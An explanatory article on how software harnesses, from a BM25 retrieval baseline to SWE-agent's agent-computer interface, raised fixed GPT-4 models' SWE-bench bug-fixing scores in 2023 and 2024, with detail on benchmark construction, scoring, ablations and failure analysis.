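# How new software harnesses raised the bug-fixing scores of fixed GPT-4 models, 2023 to 2024

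## What did the tests measure, and what does it mean to keep the model fixed?

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023 by researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago, measures how well language models repair real software. Its 2,294 problems are bug reports and feature requests that users filed on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Each problem comes with the tests that the project's developers wrote for the eventual repair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's results on a 300-problem subset ranged from 2.7% of problems fixed with an early program around the model to 28.3% with a later one, CodeR.

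A harness is the program around the model. A language model only takes in and returns text, so the harness has to fetch code for it, run the commands it writes and select the answer to submit. Many sources call this program a "scaffold". When an engineer swaps one harness for another, the model's weights (the numbers that training sets, and that determine what the model writes) stay the same. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* uses "harness" for a different program, which runs the tests on a finished answer. "Test runner" is a clearer name for that program.

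### From issue to verdict

On GitHub, an issue is a ticket that describes a bug or requests a feature, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers may merge. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned past issues and the pull requests that resolved them into test problems. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each real fix and kept only the problems where at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped problems whose tests called functions or classes that the real fix had introduced, because the issue text usually doesn't give their names. That left 2,294 problems. The web framework Django supplied 850 of these and the algebra system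 SymPy another 386, so two projects account for more than half of the score.

One of the problems comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user reported that Sphinx's napoleon extension formats the heading "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a particular configuration setting is on. The user included the source code that seemed to be at fault, examples that reproduce the error, and some version numbers. The model receives this report and the Sphinx repository as it stood before the repair. It has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change.

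The average SWE-bench issue has 195 words, while the average repository has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The real fixes edit an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. A few very large fixes raise that average (the largest edits 5,888 lines), and the median fix changes about 15 lines, usually inside a single function. A good part of the work is therefore localization, which means finding the files, functions and lines that must change.

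Jimenez and colleagues traced an attempt at the Sphinx problem by SWE-Llama, a model they had fine-tuned from the open model CodeLlama. They gave it the full contents of the files that the real fix had edited, which made the search much easier than it would be in practice. SWE-Llama changed the correct function, but its patch made the function behave as though the setting were always on, whereas the developers' fix checks the setting first. One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. The patch failed that test, so the attempt counted as a failure.

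To score a patch, the test runner restores the repository to its state before the real fix, installs it, adds the developers' new tests and applies the model's patch. If the patch does not apply, the runner trims surplus context lines, recalculates the headers and tries again. A patch that still does not apply scores zero. The runner then executes the test files that the real pull request added or changed. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the real fix and passed after it, check whether the patch solves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, check whether the patch has broken something that used to work. Every problem has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median problem has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The model does not see any of the tests used for scoring.

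A patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes, and a test missing from the output counts as failed. A patch that solves the issue but breaks one older function therefore scores the same as a patch that does nothing. A wrong patch also counts as a success if the tests don't catch the error.

The test runner changed during the period. The first version relied on software environments that users set up on their own machines, and according to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), differences between those machines led to inconsistent results. Since 27 June 2024, the runner has placed each problem in its own Docker container, a sealed environment with the required software. When the SWE-bench team ran the developers' own fixes through the new version, 2,289 of the 2,294 problems passed consistently. Some of the difference between scores from early and late 2024 may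 therefore come from the change in test runner.

### Resolve rate, pass@1 and pass@k

The resolve rate is the percentage of issues for which the submitted patch passes all the required tests. On a set of 300 issues, each success adds a third of a percentage point, so a one-point lead is only three issues. The standard error from having only *n* issues is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the resolve rate as a fraction. At a rate of 20%, it is about 2.3 points for 300 issues and 0.8 points for 2,294. Two harnesses tested on the same issues tend to find the same ones easy or hard, so the gap between them is usually less noisy than these figures suggest.

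Model outputs also vary from run to run, even with the same set-up. Pass@1 is the share of issues solved in one attempt, which *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) treats as the same as the resolve rate. Pass@k is the share of issues solved by at least one of *k* attempts. If a system fixes a certain issue three times in ten, that issue adds 0.3 to the expected number of successes under pass@1. With six independent attempts, it adds 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 0.88. When Yang and colleagues ran their harness six times on the same 300 issues, the average score varied little between runs, but the outcome on individual issues could change considerably, which puts pass@6 well above pass@1.

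Pass@k uses the hidden tests to identify which attempt succeeded, but a harness in actual use doesn't have those tests. It can generate many patches but must choose one to submit, so pass@k is a ceiling on what it can reach by choosing among *k* candidates. To choose, a harness may run the tests it does have. A patch that passes them is called plausible, whether or not it is correct.

Two pass@1 scores for the same model can involve quite different amounts of computation, because pass@1 limits the number of submissions but not the work done before each one. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness that can run a project's existing tests on its own patch and, if the patch fails, generate another, up to a set limit. Only the last patch is scored, so the result is still pass@1. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per issue and submitted whatever edits existed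 when a run reached the cap.

### Three sets of issues

Running all 2,294 issues is slow and costly. In March 2024 the SWE-bench team released a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite, which became the usual benchmark for comparing harnesses that year. The team removed issues that had fewer than 40 words or contained images, outside links, or references to other issues, pull requests or commits. They also removed issues whose real fix edited more than one file, created or deleted a file, or needed more than three separate blocks of edits, and issues whose tests check the wording of an error message. They then sampled 300 issues from the remainder, covering 11 of the 12 projects.

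The sources disagree on whether Lite is easier than the full set. The SWE-bench team says the selection preserves the original spread of difficulty, while OpenAI says the filtering made the set easier. The evidence favours OpenAI. Lite includes only short fixes to single files, whereas the average fix in the full set edits 1.7 files. Developers who rated the issues for OpenAI also estimated that an experienced engineer would need an hour or more for about 22% of the issues in the full set, but for fewer than 10% of those in Lite.

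OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified with the benchmark's creators on 13 August 2024 because it had found that some of the original problems were close to impossible. In its example, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" parameter and asks whether this is intended. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning with one exact wording. The developers settled on that wording in a discussion the model isn't given, so a sensible repair would fail.

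To find such cases, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 issues drawn at random from the full set. Each developer first had to pass an onboarding test based on 50 issues that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then separately rated each issue from 0 to 3 on whether its text was too vague and whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the issue should be removed, and OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings. By that standard, 38.3% of the issues had descriptions that were too vague, and 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct fix. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample for these or other serious defects.

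That figure may overstate how many issues were flawed, because an objection from one of three reviewers was enough to discard an issue, and OpenAI says the filter was likely overzealous. About 540 issues passed, and Verified contains 500 of them. OpenAI included as many as possible of those estimated to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random. Even so, only 45 issues in Verified are estimated to take more than an hour, while 196 are estimated to take less than 15 minutes.

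The same system can score very differently on the three sets. With GPT-4o in the best open-source harness that OpenAI tried, the resolve rate on Verified was slightly more than double the rate on the full set. Part of that difference could come from easier issues, so OpenAI also compared results within each band of difficulty. Within a band, scores on Lite were about the same as on the full set, as expected if Lite simply contains more easy issues. Scores on Verified were higher than on the full set even within bands, which is consistent with the removal of issues that no one could fairly solve. The size of the increase also suggests that some of the 68.3% of sampled issues that the developers rejected were solvable. If all of them had been impossible, the score would have roughly tripled, since a little under a third of the sample remained. It only about doubled, so the system must have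 passed some of the rejected issues.

A resolve rate therefore means little without the name of the test set, and a higher score on Verified than on the full set may not reflect any improvement. Even the name doesn't always show which issues were run. The research organisation Epoch AI runs only the 484 of Verified's 500 issues that it could validate on its own machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. It estimates that 5% to 10% of the Verified problems are still invalid.

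### Which GPT-4?

A fixed model is one dated version whose weights stay the same while the harness changes. The label "GPT-4" is much looser than that. In work on SWE-bench from 2023 and 2024 it covers at least four versions, which OpenAI names by release date:

- **gpt-4-32k-0613**, from June 2023, accepts up to 32,768 tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). It is the version that Jimenez and colleagues name when they describe their experiments.
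- **gpt-4-1106-preview**, from November 2023, belongs to the GPT-4 Turbo line and accepts 128,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent around it.
- **gpt-4-0125-preview**, from January 2024, is a later preview of GPT-4 Turbo and the version behind the first AutoCodeRover results.
- **gpt-4o-2024-05-13**, from May 2024, is a version of GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI ran in several open-source harnesses when it introduced Verified.

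The weights are the same only when the harnesses being compared run on the same one of these versions. If two harnesses both use gpt-4-1106-preview on the same issues, they have access to the same knowledge, including anything the model memorised about these repositories in training. A difference in score larger than the noise then comes from the harness or from the amount of computation it uses. Yang and colleagues assumed a fixed model and changed the commands it could use and the form in which it saw the results. The SWE-bench team has since done the reverse with a leaderboard named Bash Only, on which every model runs in the same minimal harness.

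When two scores come from different harnesses and different GPT-4 versions, both changes can affect the gap between them. OpenAI trained the later version differently, and it may also accept four times as much text, which lets a harness show it more. If a new harness on GPT-4o beats an old one on GPT-4 Turbo, the gap alone doesn't show exactly how much the harness added. Such comparisons are still somewhat useful when the gap is wide and the versions are close in ability, but they need a separate estimate of how much the change of model contributed. The weights are not public, so researchers outside OpenAI rely on the version name as evidence that the model has not changed.

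It is also unclear which version of GPT-4 produced the first scores. Jimenez and colleagues name gpt-4-32k-0613 in their description of the models, but they label the main results "GPT-4-turbo" in the current edition of their paper. Yang and colleagues report the same scores as their baseline and identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, version gpt-4-1106-preview. If they are right, the lowest GPT-4 score on Lite and the first SWE-agent results come from the same version.

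## Why did GPT-4 fix so few issues when it was only given retrieved files?

The first harness for SWE-bench used a text search to pick some files from the repository, then pasted them into one prompt along with the issue. The model replied with a patch. It couldn't open another file, run any code or try again. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo with this retrieval baseline solved 1.31% of the full set (30 of 2,294 issues) and 2.67% of Lite (8 of 300).

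### How the baseline works

The search uses BM25, a formula that ranks files by the words they share with the text of the issue. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less to the score, and long files score somewhat lower because they contain more words of every kind. BM25 ignores word order and meaning.

Suppose a repository has 1,000 files, and an issue contains the words "napoleon" and "setting". A common version of BM25 gives each word a weight of ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of files and *n* is the number that contain the word. If "napoleon" occurs in 4 files and "setting" in 400, their weights are about 5.4 and 0.9, so a match on "napoleon" counts roughly six times as much. For a file of average length, BM25 with typical constants then multiplies each weight by 2.2*f*/(*f* + 1.2), where *f* is the number of times the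 word occurs in the file. One occurrence gives a factor of 1, and ten give only 1.96. The file's score is the sum of these products over all the words in the issue.

This works well when the issue names the faulty component, as the Sphinx report about the napoleon extension did, but badly when a user describes only a symptom, because the faulty file may share few words with the description.

Jimenez and colleagues added each file's path to its text so that a filename in the issue could also match. The harness then took files in rank order until it reached a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens. In the Sphinx example, 1,558 lines of context came to 20,882 tokens. At that density, 27,000 tokens hold about 2,000 lines, less than half a percent of the average repository.

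The rest of the prompt consisted of a short instruction, the issue, an example of a patch file, and a request for a single patch that the version-control program git can apply. The model generated one patch per issue, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Slightly longer or shorter instructions did not change the results much.

GPT-4's original result was even lower than 1.31%, as it solved no issues at all. To save money, Jimenez and colleagues tested it on a random quarter of the benchmark, 574 issues, and only with the 27,000-token limit. Other models also did badly with BM25. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the full benchmark, and the later Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79%.

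### Missing files and surplus code

BM25 often failed to find the code that needed changing. In 39.8% of cases, a 27,000-token prompt included every file that the real fix edited, and in 51.3% it included at least one. In the remaining cases, almost half, the model received none of these files. It could still guess at their contents from memory, but a patch has to match the existing lines closely.

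A better retriever might have helped somewhat. Jimenez and colleagues chose BM25 because they thought dense retrievers, which compare texts by learned numerical representations of their meaning, were unsuited to long files and to matching prose against code. *PatchRecall* (2026) describes a later comparison on SWE-bench Verified in which a dense retriever found a larger share of the edited files than BM25, however many files each was allowed to return.

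Raising the token limit also put more of the right files in the prompt, but it did not raise the scores. As the limit grew from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the average share of needed files in the prompt rose from 29.6% to 51.1%. Over the same range, Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, or from about 45 issues to 28. The rate for the larger of the two SWE-Llama models fell from 0.70% to zero. Jimenez and colleagues did not run GPT-4 at several limits, so there is no comparable data for it.

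*MAGIS* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Claude 2 did worse either because the additional files were mostly irrelevant or because the model could not process long inputs well. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because longer prompts also contained more irrelevant code. Either way, pasting in more of the repository was not enough.

### What if the model gets the right files?

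Jimenez and colleagues also tested "oracle" retrieval, in which the prompt contains exactly the files that the real fix edited, as in the Sphinx example. The result estimates how well a model could do if it didn't have to find the files.

When given the right files, GPT-4 solved 1.74% of the issues, or 10 of the 574. It had solved none of them with BM25, so finding the files mattered. Claude 2 gained more percentage points, and its score on the full set more than doubled, from 1.96% to 4.80%. But even with the right files, GPT-4 failed on more than 98% of issues and Claude 2 on more than 95%, so most of the difficulty came after finding the files.

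The test slightly understates GPT-4's ability. The edited files fit in its 32,768-token window for only 84% of issues. It produced patches for 462 of the 574 issues, probably because many of the other prompts were too long, and its success rate on those 462 was about 2.2%. The edited files may also not be enough to understand a bug, since the code that calls them can be in other files.

In a further experiment, the "collapsed" oracle, the harness showed only the lines in those files that the real fix changed, plus 15 lines on either side. GPT-4's resolve rate was 3.4%, and Claude 2's rose to 5.9%. The higher score could have come from removing irrelevant code that distracts models, from revealing roughly where the edit belonged, or from letting GPT-4 attempt issues whose files had been too long. The result is often taken as evidence for the first explanation, which it supports but doesn't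 establish.

| Code in the prompt | Model | Issues | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files found by BM25 | GPT-4 (2023 run) | 574 | 0% |
| Files found by BM25 | GPT-4 Turbo | 2,294 | 1.31% |
| Files found by BM25 | GPT-4 Turbo | 300 (Lite) | 2.67% |
| Files edited in the real fix | GPT-4 (2023 run) | 574 | 1.74% |
| Only the code near the real edits | GPT-4 (2023 run) | 2,294 | 3.4% |
| Files found by BM25 | Claude 2 | 2,294 | 1.96% |
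| Files edited in the real fix | Claude 2 | 2,294 | 4.80% |
| Only the code near the real edits | Claude 2 | 2,294 | 5.9% |

The GPT-4 rows mix model versions and samples, so they can only be compared roughly. The 1.31% score, for example, comes from a later model and a different set of issues than the 1.74% score, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the right files hardly helped. In their text, Jimenez and colleagues also give GPT-4's score before the collapse as 1.3% rather than 1.74%. The Claude 2 rows all use the same model and the same issues, so they are the better guide to the effect of the prompt.

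Even in the right file, a model must find the right lines to change. For the 574 issues in the GPT-4 test, Tao and colleagues calculated each model's coverage ratio, which is the share of the lines changed by the developers that the model also changed. Claude 2 was more likely to solve an issue when its ratio was higher. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 solved too few issues to estimate this relationship reliably.

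Tao and colleagues also found that all three models were less likely to succeed when the real fix touched more files or functions. The estimated effect for GPT-4 is very large, but its exact size means little because this kind of regression produces such estimates when a model has almost no successes on multi-file fixes. The direction of the effect is consistent with the patches GPT-4 wrote. According to Jimenez and colleagues, GPT-4's patches that could be applied edited one file on average and added 4.4 lines, whereas the developers' fixes for the same issues added 8.4.

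### Patches that did not apply

Many of GPT-4's answers failed before any test ran. In a patch file, each block of changes starts with a header that gives the first line number and the number of lines, both before and after the edit. The block then lists the removed lines, the added lines and some unchanged lines around them. The model has to count the lines correctly and copy the old code accurately, and a mistake in either can make an otherwise good repair fail.

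In the GPT-4 test with BM25, patches applied for 85 of the 574 issues (14.8%), but the test runner had to repair 59 of those patches automatically. With the right files, 34% applied, and with the collapsed files, just under half did. The main results table in the original paper gives lower rates for GPT-4, 4.5% with BM25 and 13.2% with the right files. The difference is close to the number of repaired patches, so the lower rates probably count only patches that applied as written.

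GPT-4 Turbo did somewhat better on Lite, where 89 of its 300 patches (29.67%) applied and 8 of those 89 (about 9%) resolved the issue. If all 300 had applied and succeeded at the same rate, the score would have been about 9%, half of the 18% that SWE-agent later reached with the same model. That estimate is probably too high, because patches that fail to apply may come from harder issues or from prompts without the right file.

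SWE-Llama's results are further evidence that formatting was only part of the problem. Jimenez and colleagues trained this model to write patches. With files retrieved by BM25, over half of the larger version's patches applied successfully, a far higher share than GPT-4's, but it solved only 0.70% of the issues.

A model can avoid the patch format by rewriting the whole file. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files and had it do this, it resolved 2.2% of issues, down from 4.8% with patches. Long files were not the only reason, because rewriting also did worse on the half of the issues with the shortest inputs, scoring 3.9% compared with 7.8% for patches. A better edit format would have to avoid both the line counting that patches require and the copying of whole files.

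### What a single call lacked

Jimenez and colleagues sorted 76 GPT-4 patches by their test results, counting only patches that applied when the model had the right files. Ten resolved the issue. Another 30 passed none of the tests for the new behaviour but broke nothing, and 29 fixed nothing and broke something that used to work. The remaining 7 passed some of the required tests. One more small edit would therefore not have repaired most of the failures.

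Running the code could still have exposed many of them. For example, Claude 2 attempted an issue from Astropy, an astronomy library. Astropy could read a certain type of data file only if its commands were in capitals, such as "READ SERR", and a user asked for lower-case commands to work too. Claude 2 replaced the capitals in the search pattern with lower-case letters, while the developers made the match ignore case. Claude 2's patch failed the new test and some tests that had passed before. Those older tests were already in the repository, so a harness that ran them could have shown the model that its edit had broken something. Jimenez and colleagues suggested letting models run fixes against existing tests before deciding whether to submit.

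Tests alone don't help a model that has misread the task or can't see enough of the code. In another case, a user complained that Pylint, a program that checks Python code, wrongly warned about circular imports inside a certain kind of block. Claude 2 added such a block to Pylint's own source, which is a common way to fix circular imports but didn't stop the warning. The developers instead changed the part of Pylint that decides when to warn. The baseline gives a model only what BM25 retrieved, whereas search would have let it look up how that part works or follow a function to the other modules that use it.

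GPT-4 had only one try at each issue, which made these problems worse. If git rejected a patch, the harness didn't return the error message to the model, even though correcting a line number might have fixed it. GPT-4 Turbo's successful baseline attempts cost an average of $0.13 each, so there was room to spend more on each issue. The baseline lacked a way to search, feedback from running the code, an edit format that the model could use reliably, and a chance to correct mistakes.

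Later experiments with other models give mixed evidence on how much a single call can do. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, 64,000 tokens of code that included every file it needed. It solved none of 100 Verified issues in one call, but solved 31% in a simple harness where it could run commands. Its single-call patches had some of the same defects as GPT-4's, including wrong line numbers in the headers. Some patches in the study edited files that did not exist.

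However, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report in *Putting It All into Context* that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model built for very long inputs, solved 38% of Verified with no tools or scaffold when its prompt contained the whole coding environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8% the same way. But the prompt and the choice of issues seem to matter a great deal. Raju and colleagues cite a best score of only 22%, also from Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a test in *LongCodeBench* (2025) that mixes the needed files with random ones from the same repository and adds no further instructions.

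The baseline's low scores measure what GPT-4 could do with a small and often wrong selection of code. They aren't evidence that every model needs an elaborate harness. A typical SWE-bench repository was far too large even for GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window, so its harness had to select the code in advance or let the model look for it.

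## How did an interface built for the model raise the score to 18%?

In spring 2024, Yang and colleagues released SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model search the repository, edit files and run code before it submits a patch. The model issues a command, receives the result and issues another. Researchers call a model working in this loop an agent. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.00% of Lite (54 of 300 issues), compared with 2.67% for the same model in the retrieval baseline.

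Earlier agents mostly used software made for people, such as the Linux shell, where programmers type commands. Yang and colleagues argued that a language model needs different tools. A person can skim a long printout and ignore most of it, but a model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can make its output worse. The team designed a small set of commands for the model and controlled how it sees the results, and they called this combination the agent-computer interface.

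### The loop and its commands

Each run starts with three messages. The first lists the commands and the required reply format. The second is a demonstration, the full record of a successful run on a rounding bug in marshmallow, a Python library outside the 12 test projects. The third contains the issue and tips, such as reproducing the bug first and jumping to a line number instead of scrolling. Yang and colleagues wrote the tips after reading failed runs on a separate set of development issues.

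The model then replies with a short passage about what to do next, called a "thought", and exactly one command. The harness runs the command in a container that holds the repository, then returns the output, called an observation. This cycle repeats until the model submits. If a reply is malformed, the harness prompts the model for a new one, and three malformed replies in a row end the run. That happened only once in GPT-4 Turbo's attempt at the full benchmark.

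SWE-agent adds its own commands for searching, viewing and editing, and ordinary shell commands still work. One search command finds files by name, and two others search for text in a single file or a whole directory. The text searches treat code as plain text, unlike AutoCodeRover's search, which uses the code's structure. A directory search lists each matching file and its number of matches, but not the matching lines. If there are more than 50 results, the harness shows a request for a narrower search instead of the results.

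The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with a number beside each line and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a given line. To edit, it gives the numbers of the first and last lines to replace, followed by the new text. It reads both numbers off the viewer, so it avoids the line counting that spoiled many of the baseline's patches. The harness then displays the edited lines. When the model submits, the harness generates the patch from the changed files, so the model never has to write one.

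Before keeping an edit, the harness runs a linter, a program that checks code without executing it. The linter looks only for serious mistakes: syntax errors, bad indentation, undefined names and duplicate arguments. If the edit introduces one, the harness undoes it and shows the model the error, the edited code and the original code. Yang and colleagues tried shorter versions of this message and found that all three parts helped. Without the edited code, for example, the model repeated the same faulty command more often.

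The check can also block a valid change made in steps. If the model deletes a parameter from a function's first line while the body still uses it, the linter reports an undefined name and the harness rejects the edit. The model has to remove every use first or make all the changes in one edit, which is difficult if the function is longer than the viewer's window.

Every call to the model includes the record of the run so far. To save tokens, the harness replaces all but the last five observations with one-line notes giving the number of lines omitted, but it keeps the model's earlier thoughts and commands. Replacing the observations also removes old copies of files that the model has since changed. The $4 limit per issue usually allows 30 to 40 turns.

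Yang and colleagues chose the window size, the treatment of history and the randomness of the model's output by testing options on 37 development issues rather than on the test set. GPT-4 Turbo solved an average of 15.1% of the development issues with a 100-line window and 10.8% with a 200-line window.

### From reproduction script to submission

One issue that GPT-4 Turbo solved comes from Pylint, which can warn about comments that begin with certain tags, such as "TODO". A user had set the tags to "YES" and "???", but Pylint warned only about comments that began with "YES".

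The model first created a file with one comment of each kind and ran Pylint on it. Pylint printed a single warning, which confirmed the bug. Of the 286 runs that succeeded on the full benchmark, 156 began similarly, with commands to create a file, write code in it and run it.

The model then looked for the code responsible by searching for "--notes", the name of the option. The search program interpreted the two dashes as the start of one of its own options and returned an error. The model repeated the command and got the same error. It then searched for "notes" without the dashes, which returned 24 matches in 11 files. Nine of the matches were in a file called misc.py, so the model opened it.

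It scrolled down to the pattern that Pylint uses to recognise tags. The pattern required a word boundary after the tag, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character. "YES:" has a boundary between the S and the colon, but "???:" has none because question marks and colons are both punctuation, so the pattern never matched it.

The model changed the pattern to accept a tag followed by any character other than a letter, digit or underscore, or by the end of the comment. It reran Pylint on its test file and this time got both warnings. Then it deleted the file and submitted. The run took 13 commands, close to the median of 12 for successful runs on the full benchmark.

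The patch passed all the tests, but it behaves differently from the developers' fix, which accepts a tag only before a colon, a space or the end of the text. A comment that began "???!" would trigger a warning with the model's patch but not with the developers' fix. Yang and colleagues note that the model's patch may have side effects that the tests don't catch.

A failed run on a SymPy issue shows how the same tools can use up the budget. A user had reported that SymPy returned the wrong "kind" for a derivative of a matrix. The model reproduced the bug, but its search for "Derivative" matched 182 files, too many to display. It guessed at file names until it opened the right file, then searched there and found the Derivative class on line 1,053 of 3,389. It scrolled down from there one window at a time, looking for the code that sets the kind, until it reached the cost limit. Derivative had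 no such code because it inherited the property from a more general class, and the developers fixed the bug by giving Derivative its own version.

### How much came from interaction alone?

Unlike the retrieval baseline, SWE-agent lets the model interact with the repository, and it provides a special interface for doing so. To separate the effects of these two differences, Yang and colleagues also tested a shell-only agent, which works in a similar loop but has only standard Linux commands. They ran it with and without a demonstration.

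| Harness, with GPT-4 Turbo on Lite | Issues solved | Resolve rate | Average cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | 8 | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Plain shell | 22 | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Plain shell with a demonstration | 33 | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The plain shell multiplied the baseline's score by 2.75, and the demonstration multiplied it by another 1.5, for a combined factor of about 4.1. The tailored interface then multiplied the score by 1.64. Interaction through the shell therefore contributed more than the tailored interface in relative terms, but their gains in percentage points were closer, at 8.3 and 7.0.

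The interface looks more important when neither agent gets a demonstration. SWE-agent then scored 16.3%, which is 2.2 times the plain shell's 7.33%. A demonstration added 3.7 points in the shell but only 1.7 in SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues think it mainly teaches the model to write commands in the correct form, and they had designed SWE-agent's commands to be simple enough to need little explanation. Their headline gain of 10.7 points is measured from the shell without a demonstration, and their relative gain of 64% is measured from the shell with one.

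"Interaction" also covers several changes at once, from searching for files to running code, and no experiment on Lite separates them.

HumanEvalFix is a collection of small bugs, each in a single short file, so it gives a rough idea of how much an agent helps when there is no repository to search. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo fixed 87.7% of the Python problems, while earlier researchers had reported 47.0% for GPT-4 without an agent. The versions of GPT-4 may differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that being able to edit and run code helps a great deal even when the file is easy to find.

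Some of the gain came from spending more on computation. The shell agent with a demonstration cost about 11 times as much per solved issue as the baseline. SWE-agent cost only 14% more per solved issue than that shell agent and solved 21 more issues, so additional computation is unlikely to explain much of the gain from the interface. These averages leave out failed runs, which tended to cost more.

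### Removing one part at a time

Yang and colleagues then ran an ablation experiment, changing one component of SWE-agent at a time and testing each variant on Lite with the same model.

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate | Difference from 18.0% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% | −6.0 |
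| No search tool | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| 30-line viewer | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use sed, a standard Linux program that replaces text by pattern or line number. Rewriting a long file to change a few lines is slow and error-prone. With sed, a change to several lines can take several commands. Neither method displays the result, so the model had to use another turn to check it or continue without knowing whether the edit worked.

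The syntax check immediately undid any edit that introduced a syntax error, such as a misplaced bracket or wrong indentation, so GPT-4 Turbo could try again from working code. Without the check, the error stayed in the file and stopped it from running, and the model often responded by editing the same lines again and again.

GPT-4 Turbo did worse with a badly designed search tool than with no search tool. The one-by-one version copied the search function of ordinary text editors. It opened the first match in the viewer with some surrounding code, and the model could move to the next or previous match. GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match. Each step required a full call to the model and added more code to its history, so a common search term could use up the whole budget or fill the context window. When Yang and colleagues removed the search tool, the model used the standard Linux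 search commands, which return all the matches at once, and solved 11 more issues than with the one-by-one version.

In the Pylint run, for example, the search for "notes" had 24 matches. Viewing them one by one would have taken up to 23 further commands, more than the entire run needed, but the summary let the model choose the most likely file in one step. One-by-one viewing suits human programmers because they skim and give up early, in this case probably after a few matches, which GPT-4 Turbo didn't do reliably.

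The viewer results suggest a trade-off between showing the model too little code and too much. A 30-line window can cut a function in half and makes the model scroll more, while a whole file can contain thousands of irrelevant lines. Keeping the full history also adds irrelevant text, including old versions of edited files. These results fit the retrieval experiments, in which Claude 2 solved fewer issues as the amount of code in its prompt grew. The effect of history is less certain than that of the window, because keeping the full history lowered the score on the development issues by only one point.

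These effects overlap, so they should not be added together. In separate tests, removing the edit command lowered the score by 7.7 points, the search tool by 2.3, the 100-line window by 5.3, the shortened history by 3.0 and the demonstration by 1.7. These drops total 20 points, more than SWE-agent's full score of 18.0%. An issue that depends on several components can be counted as a loss in more than one test. The components also rely on one another. For example, the edit command uses the viewer's line numbers.

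Without the edit command, the model also scored slightly lower than the 11.0% it reached with a plain shell and a demonstration. The search and viewing tools therefore gave no measurable advantage when the model lacked a good way to edit. With the edit command, removing search lowered the score by 2.3 points and changing the viewer lowered it by up to 5.3, so what a component adds depends on which others are present.

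Chance affects the smaller differences. Six runs of the standard SWE-agent scored between 17.33% and 18.67%, averaging 17.94% with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. If the variants vary about as much, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. All the differences in the table are larger than that, but the smallest is only five issues and could easily change on 300 other issues. The losses from removing the edit command, showing results one by one and showing whole files are more reliable.

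### Where the failed runs went wrong

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 failed runs on Lite into nine categories, using the record of each run and the developers' fix. In 52.0% of them, the model had changed a reasonable part of the code, but its fix was wrong or too specific to the example in the issue. In another 23.4%, the model submitted one invalid edit after another and never recovered. The remaining quarter includes runs in which the model never found the right file or the right place in it, reached its spending limit, or gave up early.

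These proportions are approximate, since the researchers labelled only 15 runs by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 13 (87%). It is still plausible that, once the model could search, most of its failures came from writing the wrong fix, which a better search tool alone would not prevent.

SWE-agent, which searches for the files to edit, chose them more accurately than a system that used BM25 retrieval. Yang and colleagues compared the files each system edited with those in the developers' fix, using the F1 score, which is high only if a system edits most of the right files and few wrong ones. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo scored 59.05%, compared with 45.47% for BM25 retrieval with Claude 3 Opus. The two systems used different models, so the difference can't be attributed to search alone.

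Editing remained difficult even with the syntax check. On the full benchmark, 1,185 of the 2,294 runs (51.7%) had at least one rejected edit, and one run had 33. A new attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. The drop doesn't prove that a failure makes the next attempt worse, because edits that are rejected once may just be harder. Of the 286 runs that solved their issue, 113 had recovered from at least one rejected edit, which is about 40% (Yang and colleagues print 31.5%, apparently by mistake).

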